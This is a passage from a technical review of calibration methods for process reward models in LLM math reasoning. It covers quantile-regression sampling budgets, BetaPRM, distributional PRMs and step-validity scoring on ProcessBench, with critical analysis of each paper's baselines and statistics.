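The savings on MMLU are much larger than the 19–24% that Zhang and colleagues achieved on MATH, but the attention probe can stop the model earlier. It supplies the answer itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the model to write one, as the gate on MATH does. This works only when the possible answers are known in advance. Many MMLU questions also require recall more than reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 often gave the right answer when the researchers cut it off at the very beginning. A static budget of a few hundred tokens might therefore have saved a great deal as well. The paper doesn't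 compare the probe with such a budget, so it's unclear how much of the saving comes from the probe and how much from the easy questions.

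## Setting the sampling budget with a process reward model

A budget gate sets how many traces a model writes, unlike an early-exit gate, which shortens a single trace. Budget gates are usually applied to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N complete solutions to a question and a PRM picks the highest-scoring one. A fixed N of 64 wastes compute on questions the model nearly always gets right. Park and colleagues therefore have the PRM estimate the model's probability of success from the question alone, and sample fewer solutions when the estimate is high.

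They tested six models on MATH500 and the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Two of the models, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, are the DeepSeek models that the previous section called Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. The PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B unless stated otherwise.

### One score for every model

A PRM's only input is text, so it gives a question the same score no matter which model will answer it. It is calibrated for a model only if its mean score equals that model's average success rate. On MATH500, a single attempt is right 23% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 80% of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the PRM can't be calibrated for both. ECE is at least the difference between the mean score and the average success rate, so the PRM's ECEs for these two models must add up to at least 0.57. Once a model has written some steps, the text may contain evidence of the model's ability, but two models continuing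 from identical text still get identical scores.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* splits the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score, $q_1$ the success probability of the model that produced the training rollouts, and $q_2$ that of the model now in use:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

If $r$ is 0.85, $q_1$ is 0.80 and $q_2$ is 0.30, the PRM's score is only 0.05 too high for the quantity it learned, but 0.55 too high for the current model. More training data of the same kind can reduce only the 0.05 error.

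The Qwen team built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to judge whether a step is valid, not to forecast success. Some of the "overestimation" in this study therefore also comes from reading the model's score as a probability of success.

### Labels and quantile regression

To adapt the PRM to a model, Park and colleagues took 500 questions from the MATH training set and had the model write eight traces for each. They sampled eight rollouts from every partial trace and used the share that were correct, $\tilde p$, as its label. With 20 steps per trace, this takes 640,000 rollouts, with a separate set for each of the six models.

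Ordinary training on these labels would teach the PRM to predict roughly the average success probability of cases it cannot distinguish. This average can be a poor basis for a budget. Suppose 60% of such cases have a success probability of 0.9 and the other 40% have one of 0.1. A budget based on the mean, 0.58, would be a handful of samples, which is far too few for the hard cases. Park and colleagues therefore train the PRM to predict quantiles. The 10% quantile is the value that the success probability falls below in one case out of ten.

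For a quantile level $\beta$ and a prediction $r$, the loss is

$$\ell_\beta = \beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ r - \tilde p)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a prediction that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18 and one that is 0.2 too low costs 0.02. Raising $r$ slightly increases the expected loss by $1-\beta$ times the chance that $\tilde p$ lies below $r$, and reduces it by $\beta$ times the chance that $\tilde p$ lies above. The two effects balance when

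$$P(\tilde p < r) = \beta$$

which is the definition of the quantile.

The fine-tuned PRM has three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, which all start out equal to the original score. Fine-tuning adds small trainable matrices to some layers and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the original score remains available. Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile to set the budget and the original score to pick the best solution.

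### From a probability to a number of samples

If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $N$ samples are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a chance of at least $C$ that one or more are correct, this must not exceed $1 - C$. Taking logarithms gives

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up and capped at 64. The researchers set $C = 0.99$. A success probability of 0.9 then requires 2 samples, 0.3 requires 13 and 0.1 requires 44. Below about 0.07, the formula exceeds the cap.

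For small $p$, $N$ is close to $4.6/p$, so halving the estimate doubles the budget. The same absolute error therefore changes the budget much more when $p$ is small, although ECE weights it equally at any $p$. Scoring a question 0.95 instead of 0.90 leaves the budget at 2, but scoring it 0.15 instead of 0.10 lowers the budget from 44 to 29.

In the example with 60% easy and 40% hard cases, the choice of estimate makes a large difference:

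| Estimate used | Value | Samples | Chance of at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.90 | 2 | 67% |
| Mean | 0.58 | 6 | 79% |
| 10% quantile | 0.10 | 44 | 99.6% |

The three estimates are the exact median, mean and quantile, but only the quantile gives a budget that reaches the 99% target. Park and colleagues prove more generally that if a quantile of level $\tilde\beta$ is validated on held-out data, the sampling budget has no cap and the selector is perfect, the chance of success is at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$. For $C = 0.99$ and $\tilde\beta = 0.1$, this lower bound is 89%.

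The labels add more caution than the researchers may have intended. With only eight rollouts, $\tilde p$ varies by chance even when the true probability is known, and the loss sees only $\tilde p$. An estimator that knew every success probability exactly would still minimise its loss by predicting the 10% quantile of this noisy share:

| True $p$ | Samples needed | 10% quantile of the share of eight rollouts | Samples ordered |
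|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.25 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 0.125 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 0 | 64 |

Any question with a success probability of 0.25 or less would get the full budget, because all eight rollouts on such a question fail at least 10% of the time. A real network smooths over these jumps, but the direction of the bias is the same. More rollouts per label would reduce the bias.

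### Calibration before and after

Park and colleagues compared the PRM's scores with rollout shares on both test sets, using the median prediction after fine-tuning. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the approximate ECE of an estimator that always outputs 0. This ECE equals the model's average success rate.

| Model | MATH500, original | MATH500, fine-tuned | AIME, original | AIME, fine-tuned | AIME, always 0 |
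|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.09 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.14 |

For R1-Qwen-7B, the original scores are off by 11 percentage points on MATH500 and by 51 on AIME. Histograms show that most errors are overestimates, and that overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. On MATH500, fine-tuning lowers ECE by little more than 0.01 for the two Qwen-2.5 models.

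On AIME, the fine-tuned PRM is clearly better calibrated than an estimator that always outputs 0 for only one of the six models, R1-Qwen-7B. For the other five, always outputting 0 would have had about the same ECE or a lower one. Fine-tuning did improve the PRM's calibration on AIME, even though it used only MATH questions, and the PRM has evidently learned to recognise questions that are too hard for the model.

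Another measure, the average calibration error, gives every bin equal weight. On MATH500, it rises after fine-tuning from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. These increases may not be real, because the published values for the original scores may contain a copying error. For all six models on MATH500, those values match the ECE to four decimals. Such a match would normally require every bin to hold the same number of scores, and it disappears on AIME and after fine-tuning.

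Individual predictions remain imprecise. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the share of successful rollouts falls from 0.148 to 0.083. Chance variation among the eight rollouts accounts for at most 0.031 of that 0.083, so the typical error in the predicted success probability is still about 0.23 or more.

The gate uses the 10% quantile, which none of these figures describes. ECE can be high even when the median is predicted exactly. In the example with easy and hard cases, the median is 0.90 and the average success rate is 0.58, so ECE is 0.32. The paper doesn't report whether the success probability falls below the predicted 10% quantile in 10% of cases, which is the natural check.

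### What the gate saved

These are the results on MATH500. The budget is the average number of samples as a share of 64:

| Model | One sample | 64 samples | Gate, original scores | Gate, fine-tuned | Budget, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.226 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.462 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.466 | 0.644 | 0.467 | 0.622 | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.697 | 0.766 | 0.697 | 0.754 | 25% |
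| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.837 | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.673 | 0.824 | 0.673 | 0.804 | 34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.857 | 31% |

With the original scores, the gate used 1.6% of the budget for every model, or 1.04 samples per question, and accuracy was no better than with a single sample. With the fine-tuned scores, the gate saved between a third and three quarters of the samples and lost one to two percentage points of accuracy.

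On AIME it saved almost nothing:

| Model | One sample | 64 samples | Gate, fine-tuned | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.093 | 0.150 | 0.152 | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.089 | 0.117 | 0.189 | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.078 | 0.183 | 0.122 | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.141 | 0.267 | 0.180 | 96% |

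Three models lost accuracy, R1-Qwen-7B the most. However, leaving out 4% of the samples can hardly eliminate a third of the correct answers. The accuracies for 64 samples all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 60, which suggests a single run, whereas the gate's accuracies are averages over 100 trials. Luck in that single run probably explains much of the loss for R1-Qwen-7B and of the gain for Qwen-2.5-7B.

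The high budgets on AIME follow from the formula, which orders the most samples for the least promising questions. Llama-3.2-1B got its full 64 samples on problems that it almost never solves. Park and colleagues call this choice perhaps too optimistic and mention two alternatives: admitting defeat, or passing the question to a stronger model. A rule based on cost would do this automatically. After $n$ samples, one more raises the chance of having a correct one by $p(1-p)^n$, so it is worth buying only while this exceeds its cost. If a sample costs 1% of the value of a correct answer, the two rules compare as follows:

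| $p$ | Samples for a 99% chance, up to 64 | Samples worth their cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.005 | 64 | 0 |

The cost-based rule also needs calibrated probabilities, and at the low end it needs them to be quite precise.

Both rules assume that the PRM always picks a correct solution if there is one. This assumption fails badly with another PRM, ReasonEval-7B. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B is right 75.6% of the time with one sample, but only 62.8% of the time when ReasonEval-7B picks the best of 64, because more samples give it more chances to pick a wrong answer. The original ReasonEval scores led to about five samples and 71.9% accuracy, while the fine-tuned scores led to about 11 samples and 70.2%. A better estimate of $p$ can't help if the PRM's selections get worse as the number of samples grows.

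Park and colleagues also applied the formula to beam search, which extends several partial traces in parallel and keeps the best. Their standard version keeps eight partial traces and samples eight continuations of each, for a total of 64. If the least promising of the eight traces has an estimated success probability of 0.3, the formula gives a total of 13 continuations, so two per trace are enough. On MATH500, this version of the gate raised R1-Llama-8B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.4% with 40% of the usual budget. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't compare these results with those from the original scores, so it is unclear how much calibration contributed to the result.

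Generating the labels also takes compute. If a rollout is on average half as long as a full solution, 640,000 rollouts take as much compute as 320,000 solutions. At the savings measured on MATH500, the gate would save that much compute after roughly 6,500 to 14,000 questions, depending on the model. A gate that scores only bare questions could work with far fewer labels, since it doesn't need those on partial traces.

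### How much of this is calibration?

Comparing the original and fine-tuned scores measures the combined effect of three changes. Fine-tuning puts the scores on the right scale for each model, lets the PRM use information about the question that it did not use before, and replaces a single estimate with a conservative lower quantile.

The original scores are also a weak baseline. The formula allots a single sample only if the score is at least 0.99, so an average of 1.04 samples means that at least 96% of the MATH500 questions scored that high. The PRM was scoring a solution with no steps, so there were no errors to lower the score. Any method that drew more samples would have been more accurate.

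The published tables don't include a static budget of the same average size, which would be the fairest simple baseline for the gate. Its accuracy can be roughly estimated from the results at 1 and 64 samples. If accuracy rose in proportion to $\log N$ between them, a static budget of 41 samples would give Llama-3.2-1B an accuracy of 0.449, compared with 0.462 for the gate. Across the six models, the gate would be ahead by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. If accuracy levels off before 64 samples, as it often does, the static budget would narrow that gap or beat the gate.

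A second baseline would be the original scores with a larger multiplier. $C$ enters the formula only through $\log(1-C)$, so changing it scales every budget by the same factor. A score of 0.99 would get 20 samples if $1-C$ were $10^{-40}$, which is unrealistic as a probability but causes no problem if $C$ is treated as a tuning parameter. If the small differences between scores above 0.99 reflect difficulty, this baseline would recover part of the gain without any fine-tuning. Park and colleagues varied $C$ and the quantile, and found that even the 90% quantile often kept accuracy fairly high while greatly reducing the number of samples. This suggests that the cautious quantile isn't essential in every setting.

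Results with a third PRM, the one from *Math-Shepherd*, suggest that the advantage shrinks when the original scores are more sensible. That PRM learned from rollouts, and its original scores lead to 5.5 samples per question on MATH500:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Budget | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.321 | 9% | 0.363 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 9% | 0.545 | 25% |
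| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.752 | 9% | 0.741 | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.844 | 9% | 0.835 | 10% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.749 | 9% | 0.777 | 31% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.814 | 9% | 0.821 | 25% |

For the two Qwen-2.5 models, the original scores give higher accuracy with fewer samples than the fine-tuned scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning raises accuracy by 0.3 points but nearly triples the sampling budget.

Park and colleagues compared quantile regression with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning only on calibration, where it did better, especially on AIME. The test inside the gate comes from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, on four benchmarks of questions with images and at most 16 samples. Its own method, BayesianPRM, combines 20 prediction heads and shifts weight toward the lower predictions. The averages are:

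| Method | ECE | Accuracy, always 16 samples | Accuracy, budget gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | 0.297 | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.290 | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.280 | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| Quantile regression | 0.187 | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.126 | 56.8% | 56.1% |

Quantile regression beats isotonic regression by 0.7 points of accuracy with the gate, and by 0.9 points when both always use 16 samples. With a fixed number of samples, the scores are used only to pick the best solution, so the advantage in accuracy seems to come from better ranking. There is no sign that quantile regression sets better budgets, but the paper doesn't report how many samples each gate used, so savings could still differ.

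The same paper includes a nearly direct test of whether better calibration improves the gate. Its main experiments train BayesianPRM on rollouts from the older InternVL2.5 models. For the table above, the researchers relabelled a fifth of the data with rollouts from InternVL3-8B, the model that answers the test questions. Average ECE fell from 0.186 to 0.126, which supports the argument that labels should come from the model answering the questions. Despite this large improvement in calibration, the gate's accuracy barely changed, from 56.07% to 56.14%, though the result isn't conclusive without the sampling budgets.

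### BetaPRM: a score with a width

Park and colleagues' three quantiles give some idea of how uncertain the PRM is. Li and colleagues make this uncertainty a second output. Their BetaPRM describes the success probability at each step by a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can be narrow or wide. The mean $\mu$ is the usual Yes/No score. An added linear layer outputs the concentration $\kappa$, and the standard deviation is

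$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.8$, $\sigma$ is 0.18 at $\kappa = 4$ and 0.04 at $\kappa = 99$.

BetaPRM learns both outputs from counts of successful rollouts. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predicted distribution gives to the observed count. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, a very narrow distribution around 0.75 gives this count a probability of 0.225, for a loss of 1.5. A flat distribution makes all 17 possible counts equally likely, for a loss of 2.8. A very narrow distribution around 0.25 has a loss of 10.3. A confident wrong prediction therefore increases the loss much more than a vague one does, so $\kappa$ should rise only where the mean is reliable.

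A second term in the loss multiplies $\kappa$ by the gap between $\mu$ and the observed share. Removing this term lowered average accuracy in best-of-16 selection from 36.7% to 35.6%. But including it makes $\sigma$ harder to interpret. The observed share differs from the true probability by chance, so the term lowers $\kappa$ even where $\mu$ equals the true probability. The resulting distributions are wider than the counts alone would justify.

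The gate built on BetaPRM decides when to stop by comparing solutions rather than using the budget formula. It starts with four solutions and gives each one a score $S$, the average of $\mu - 0.5\sigma$ over its steps, and a width $U$, the average $\sigma$. It stops if the leader's lower limit, $S - 0.3U$, exceeds every rival's upper limit, $S + 0.3U$. For example, a leader with $S = 0.80$ and $U = 0.10$ has a lower limit of 0.77. A rival with $S = 0.70$ and $U = 0.15$ has an upper limit of 0.745, so the gate can stop. If the rival's width were 0.25, its upper limit would be 0.775 and the gate would continue.

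To continue, the system takes the rival with the highest upper limit and finds its first step where $\mu - \sigma$ is below 0.3, or its most uncertain step if there is none. It discards that step and everything after it, then samples four new continuations, up to a total of 16 solutions.

The stopping test needs less calibration than the budget formula. Adding the same amount to every mean doesn't change its result if the widths stay the same, because only the differences between solutions count. Stopping therefore doesn't imply that the answer is likely to be right, since a solution with a score of 0.3 can be far enough ahead of three worse ones to stop sampling. The repairs do depend on the scale of the means, because the system chooses where to cut a solution by comparing $\mu - \sigma$ with a fixed cutoff.

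Li and colleagues compared the gate with a fixed 16 solutions on benchmarks of mathematical questions with images. With a PRM based on InternVL2.5-8B, they found:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 16 solutions | Accuracy, gate | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 25.0% | 26.3% | 30% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.3% | 16.7% | 17% |
| MathVerse | 44.5% | 45.6% | 34% |
| MathVista | 60.9% | 62.2% | 30% |

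The largest saving is 33.57%, on MathVerse. With a PRM based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gate saved 19–33% and gained 0.7 to 2.0 points. These gains are small. The percentages for OlympiadBench imply a test set of about 150 questions, so a gain of 1.3 points there is two more correct answers.

Accuracy rises when the system samples less. When Li and colleagues switched off early stopping but kept the repairs, accuracy fell below that of the fixed budget on three of the four benchmarks. They suggest that additional solutions can lead an imperfect selector to choose a wrong one. If so, a smaller fixed budget might also improve accuracy. Sampling 11 solutions instead of 16 would save about 31% of the tokens without a gate, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of that budget.

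Another experiment replaced BetaPRM with a standard PRM and used $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as the width. On MathVision, with the InternVL2.5-8B version, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 22.4% and token use rose by 27%. At the same mean, this width is larger than BetaPRM's $\sigma$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa+1}$, but the multiplier stayed at 0.3, so the gate would stop less often even if the two widths ranked the steps identically. The means also came from a different PRM. The experiment therefore shows that BetaPRM works better in this gate, but it does not establish that the learned concentration is the reason.

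Li and colleagues report neither ECE nor Brier scores for BetaPRM, but *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* retrained it from the published code and measured both. Averaged over four benchmarks, the ECE of BetaPRM's mean was 0.286, slightly worse than the 0.257 of a standard PRM, and its Brier score was 0.225 compared with 0.209. BetaPRM was still 0.7 points better at picking the best of 16 solutions. These results come from the developers of a competing method, who measured success with InternVL3-8B, although the training rollouts came from InternVL2.5 models. Even so, they suggest that any benefit BetaPRM brings to a gate doesn't come from a better calibrated mean. Nobody has checked whether its widths are accurate, for instance by counting how often the success probability falls within one $\sigma$ of the mean.

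### Predicting the whole distribution

Quantile regression can only predict the quantile levels fixed during training. Its outputs are also independent, so the predicted 80% quantile can come out below the 70% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible. In one dimension, the optimal way to do this keeps points in order, so it maps each quantile of the first distribution to the same quantile of the second.

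The method learns a map from the PRM's scores to the rollout shares, and the map depends on the PRM's hidden state for the partial trace. The researchers train a network that is convex in the score and use its slope with respect to the score as the map. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so quantiles can't cross. An operator can compute any quantile from the trained network.

Ma and colleagues also change the budget rule. Instead of picking one quantile, they average the chance of success over $M$ predicted quantiles $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and take the smallest $N$ for which

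$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1-(1-p_m)^N\Big] \ge C$$

In the earlier example with 60% easy and 40% hard cases, this rule gives 36 samples for a 99% chance. The mean gave 6, far too few, and the 10% quantile gave 44, slightly more than necessary. The rule computes the probability that the target specifies, but the whole distribution must be accurate, including the low end.

Calibration improved on most tests with the Qwen PRM. For R1-Qwen-7B, ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.031 on MATH500 and from 0.770 to 0.423 on AIME. The MATH500 values are too favourable because they include questions from the training set. The AIME value is still very high, since an estimator that always output 0 would have had an ECE of at most about 0.23. This bound follows from the original ECE of 0.770, which implies an average success rate of at most about 0.23 because nearly all the original errors were overestimates.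 Park and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.508 for the same PRM and model before any adjustment, so the values in the two papers aren't comparable. Ma and colleagues' own comparison with quantile regression doesn't show which method is better either, because their version of quantile regression trains only a linear layer on stored hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM itself.

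With the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, the method worsened calibration on AIME for four of the six models. For R1-Qwen-7B, ECE rose from 0.220 to 0.550. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to PRMs that rank solutions poorly and to differences between training and test problems. The map was trained only on MATH questions, and its construction does not ensure accuracy on hidden states unlike those in its training data.

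They plot the gate's accuracy against budget. With the original scores, raising $C$ from 0.5 to 0.999 hardly changed the budget, and accuracy stayed flat. With the new distributions, accuracy rose steadily with the budget, and R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their best accuracy on MATH500 with about a tenth of the 64 samples. The main comparison is again with the original scores and not with a static budget, which would also give a rising curve. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, where accuracy stayed near zero at any budget, they say the method recognised the questions as unsolvable and did not oversample them. But their budget rule calls for all 64 samples whenever the target is out of reach, so the gate uses the maximum on questions it recognises as unsolvable.

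## Estimating whether each step is valid

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which forecast success on AIME poorly, looks far better at its own task of judging whether steps are valid. In November 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reported an ECE of 0.012 for the model's step scores after recalibrating them on 100 labelled solutions. Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor, who wrote the paper, work for FuturixAI, whose own model, FxAI-DM, beat the PRM in their tests.

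### Finding the first error

The labels come from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues had 12 open models write the solutions and kept equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Experts with a reference solution then marked the first faulty step, if any. They found an error in 2,221 solutions.

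One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The first step of the solution states that the cosine repeats every 360°, and the second reduces 568° to 208°. Both steps are valid. The third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign and leads toward 28 instead of 152. An estimator gets credit only if it identifies the third step as invalid.

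A PRM scores every step, so the test needs a cutoff. The first step that scores below the cutoff is the predicted error, and if no step does, the prediction is that the solution has no errors. Suppose the first four steps of the cosine solution score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30. A cutoff of 0.5 correctly picks the third step. A cutoff of 0.96 would pick the second and a cutoff of 0.35 the fourth, and both would count as failures.

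Let $A_f$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the estimator finds the exact step, and $A_c$ the share of clean solutions that it passes. ProcessBench combines them into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_f A_c}{A_f + A_c}$$

On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B identifies the exact step containing the error in 55.2% of faulty solutions and passes 83.0% of error-free ones, for an F1 of 66.3. An estimator that never flags a step passes every error-free solution but finds no errors, so its F1 is 0.

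F1 can be modest even if the scores separate valid from faulty steps very well, because a clean solution passes only if none of its steps scores below the cutoff. If a clean solution had eight steps, and each independently had a 3% chance of scoring below the cutoff, only 78% of such solutions would pass.

F1 doesn't measure calibration if the cutoff is tuned on labelled data, since Platt scaling would only move the best cutoff. Researchers also tune the cutoff on different data. For PRMs that output a numerical score, Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff with the highest F1 on GSM8K, whereas *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used the MATH problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the cutoff on the same 100 solutions they used for recalibration. Small differences between F1 scores from different papers may therefore be due to how the cutoff was tuned.

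The exact location of an error is the least certain part of such labels. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. ProcessBench kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, so its errors are probably easier to locate than those in the solutions a gate would check in practice. Checking steps is still worthwhile with these newer models, because 24 of the 154 physics solutions with a correct answer contained a reasoning error.

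### Probabilities over named options

FxAI-DM is a language model of about 26 billion parameters, built on Qwen3.8-27B. Its input is a problem with a response, a question about them, and a list of up to 255 named options. It outputs a probability for each option instead of text. An output layer computes these probabilities, which sum to 1, from the last hidden state. FuturixAI trained this layer on general decisions, without labels on reasoning steps.

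For the main ProcessBench results, the model judges whether step k is correct from only the problem and the steps up to k, so a gate could use this method while a solution is still being written. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tried asking the model once per solution which step contains the first error, with the options "none", "step 1", "step 2" and so on. This needs far fewer passes through the model and did almost as well, with an average F1 of 76.4 compared with 77.0 for judging each step separately, both without calibration labels. But the model has to read the finished solution first, so this method can't reject a step before the next one is written.

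The comparison includes a "softmax judge", which uses the original Qwen3.8-27B with the same prompt and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters as its next token. Any difference between this judge and FuturixAI's model therefore comes from FuturixAI's training, not from model size.

Language models tend to favour options in certain positions. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask every question twice, with the options in forward and in reverse order, and average the two probabilities. If "correct" gets 0.90 when it comes first and 0.80 when it comes second, the average is 0.85. On one benchmark of judged answers, skipping this correction lowered the softmax judge's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, while FxAI-DM lost at most 0.8 points on any such benchmark. The two orders cover every possible ordering of two options, but with nine options the fifth stays in the middle both times,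 so reversal can't correct a preference for the middle of the list.

Finally, Platt scaling corrects the averaged probability. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that working on log-odds lets an already calibrated score pass through unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. For judging whole answers to MATH problems, the fit gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 for FxAI-DM, and a = 0.72 and b = −0.80 for the softmax judge. The softmax judge was much more overconfident, so its raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.69, while the same score from FxAI-DM becomes 0.85.

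### Similar ECE, different estimators

A separate Platt fit on 100 labelled solutions calibrates the step scores. The labels in a faulty solution end at its first error, so these solutions contain roughly 490 labelled steps. ProcessBench has 16,548 labelled steps in total, of which 2,221 (13%) are errors.

The first row of the next table shows approximately what a constant score would achieve if it were set to the share of valid steps in the same 100 solutions. This row is not from the paper.

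| Estimator | Labelled solutions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 0.012 | 0.116 | 0.5 |
| Softmax judge | 0 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.940 |
| Softmax judge | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
| FxAI-DM | 0 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.972 |
| FxAI-DM | 100 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |

After recalibration, the three real estimators have ECEs between 0.011 and 0.015, and the useless constant's ECE is in the same range. These differences are hard to tell from noise. Each test half contains about 8,300 steps, so even a perfectly calibrated estimator would have an ECE of up to about 0.006 by chance, or more if errors within a solution are related.

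Their Brier scores do differ. Compared with the constant, the softmax judge halves the Brier score, the PRM lowers it by 56% and FxAI-DM lowers it by 65%. All three have little calibration error left, so almost all of this difference comes from how well they distinguish valid steps from faulty ones.

ECE is even more misleading when only one of two estimators has been recalibrated. Without any labels, FxAI-DM has six times the ECE of the recalibrated PRM, but it has the same Brier score and ranks steps better. Choosing by ECE would favor the PRM, although fitting two parameters is enough to make FxAI-DM the better estimator.

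Recalibration did help the softmax judge. Its raw scores had a worse Brier score than the constant prediction, despite an AUROC of 0.940. The Platt fit cut the Brier score by more than half without changing the ranking.

The same pattern appears when the estimators judge whole answers. After fitting on 100 labels, FxAI-DM and the softmax judge had ECEs of 0.058 and 0.059 on PPE, a collection of answers from several models. Their Brier scores were 0.184 and 0.222, and their AUROCs were 0.809 and 0.709.

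The F1 scores agree with the Brier scores on the order of the three estimators:

| Estimator, 100 labelled solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax judge | 72.5 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 81.1 | 77.3 | 65.9 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| FxAI-DM | 81.6 | 79.9 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |

FxAI-DM beat the PRM in all 20 random splits, but the splits reuse the same 3,400 solutions, so this is much weaker evidence than 20 separate tests. The average lead of five points is still too large to be luck. The half-point lead on GSM8K, which has only 400 solutions, could easily be luck.

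The difference in size is a more serious problem for the comparison, since FxAI-DM has almost four times as many parameters as the PRM. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team also released a PRM with 72 billion parameters and reported an average F1 of 78.3, slightly above FxAI-DM's 77.2. ProcessBench has been public since December 2024, so Qwen3.8-27B's training data may include its problems or labels. That would help both FxAI-DM and the softmax judge, but not the older PRM.

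### The same PRM and two different events

An ECE of 0.012 for step validity is compatible with the large errors that Park and colleagues found for the same PRM:

| | Step validity | Success on MATH500 | Success on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | The step is right | R1-Qwen-7B ends with the right answer | R1-Qwen-7B ends with the right answer |
| How often it happens | 87% of labelled steps | 76% of attempts | 14% of attempts |
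| Scores recalibrated | Yes | No | No |
| ECE | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

A perfect judge of step validity would do badly in the last column. The first step of a solution to an AIME problem often restates the conditions or introduces a variable, so the judge would score it near 1. If the model then solves the problem 14% of the time, that score overestimates the chance of success by about 85 percentage points.

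Recalibration accounts for an unknown part of the contrast. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't report the ECE of the PRM's raw step scores, and the softmax judge's ECE on the same steps was 0.211 before recalibration. The Platt fit also used solutions from the same benchmark as the test, whereas Park and colleagues' AIME problems were harder than the PRM's usual material.

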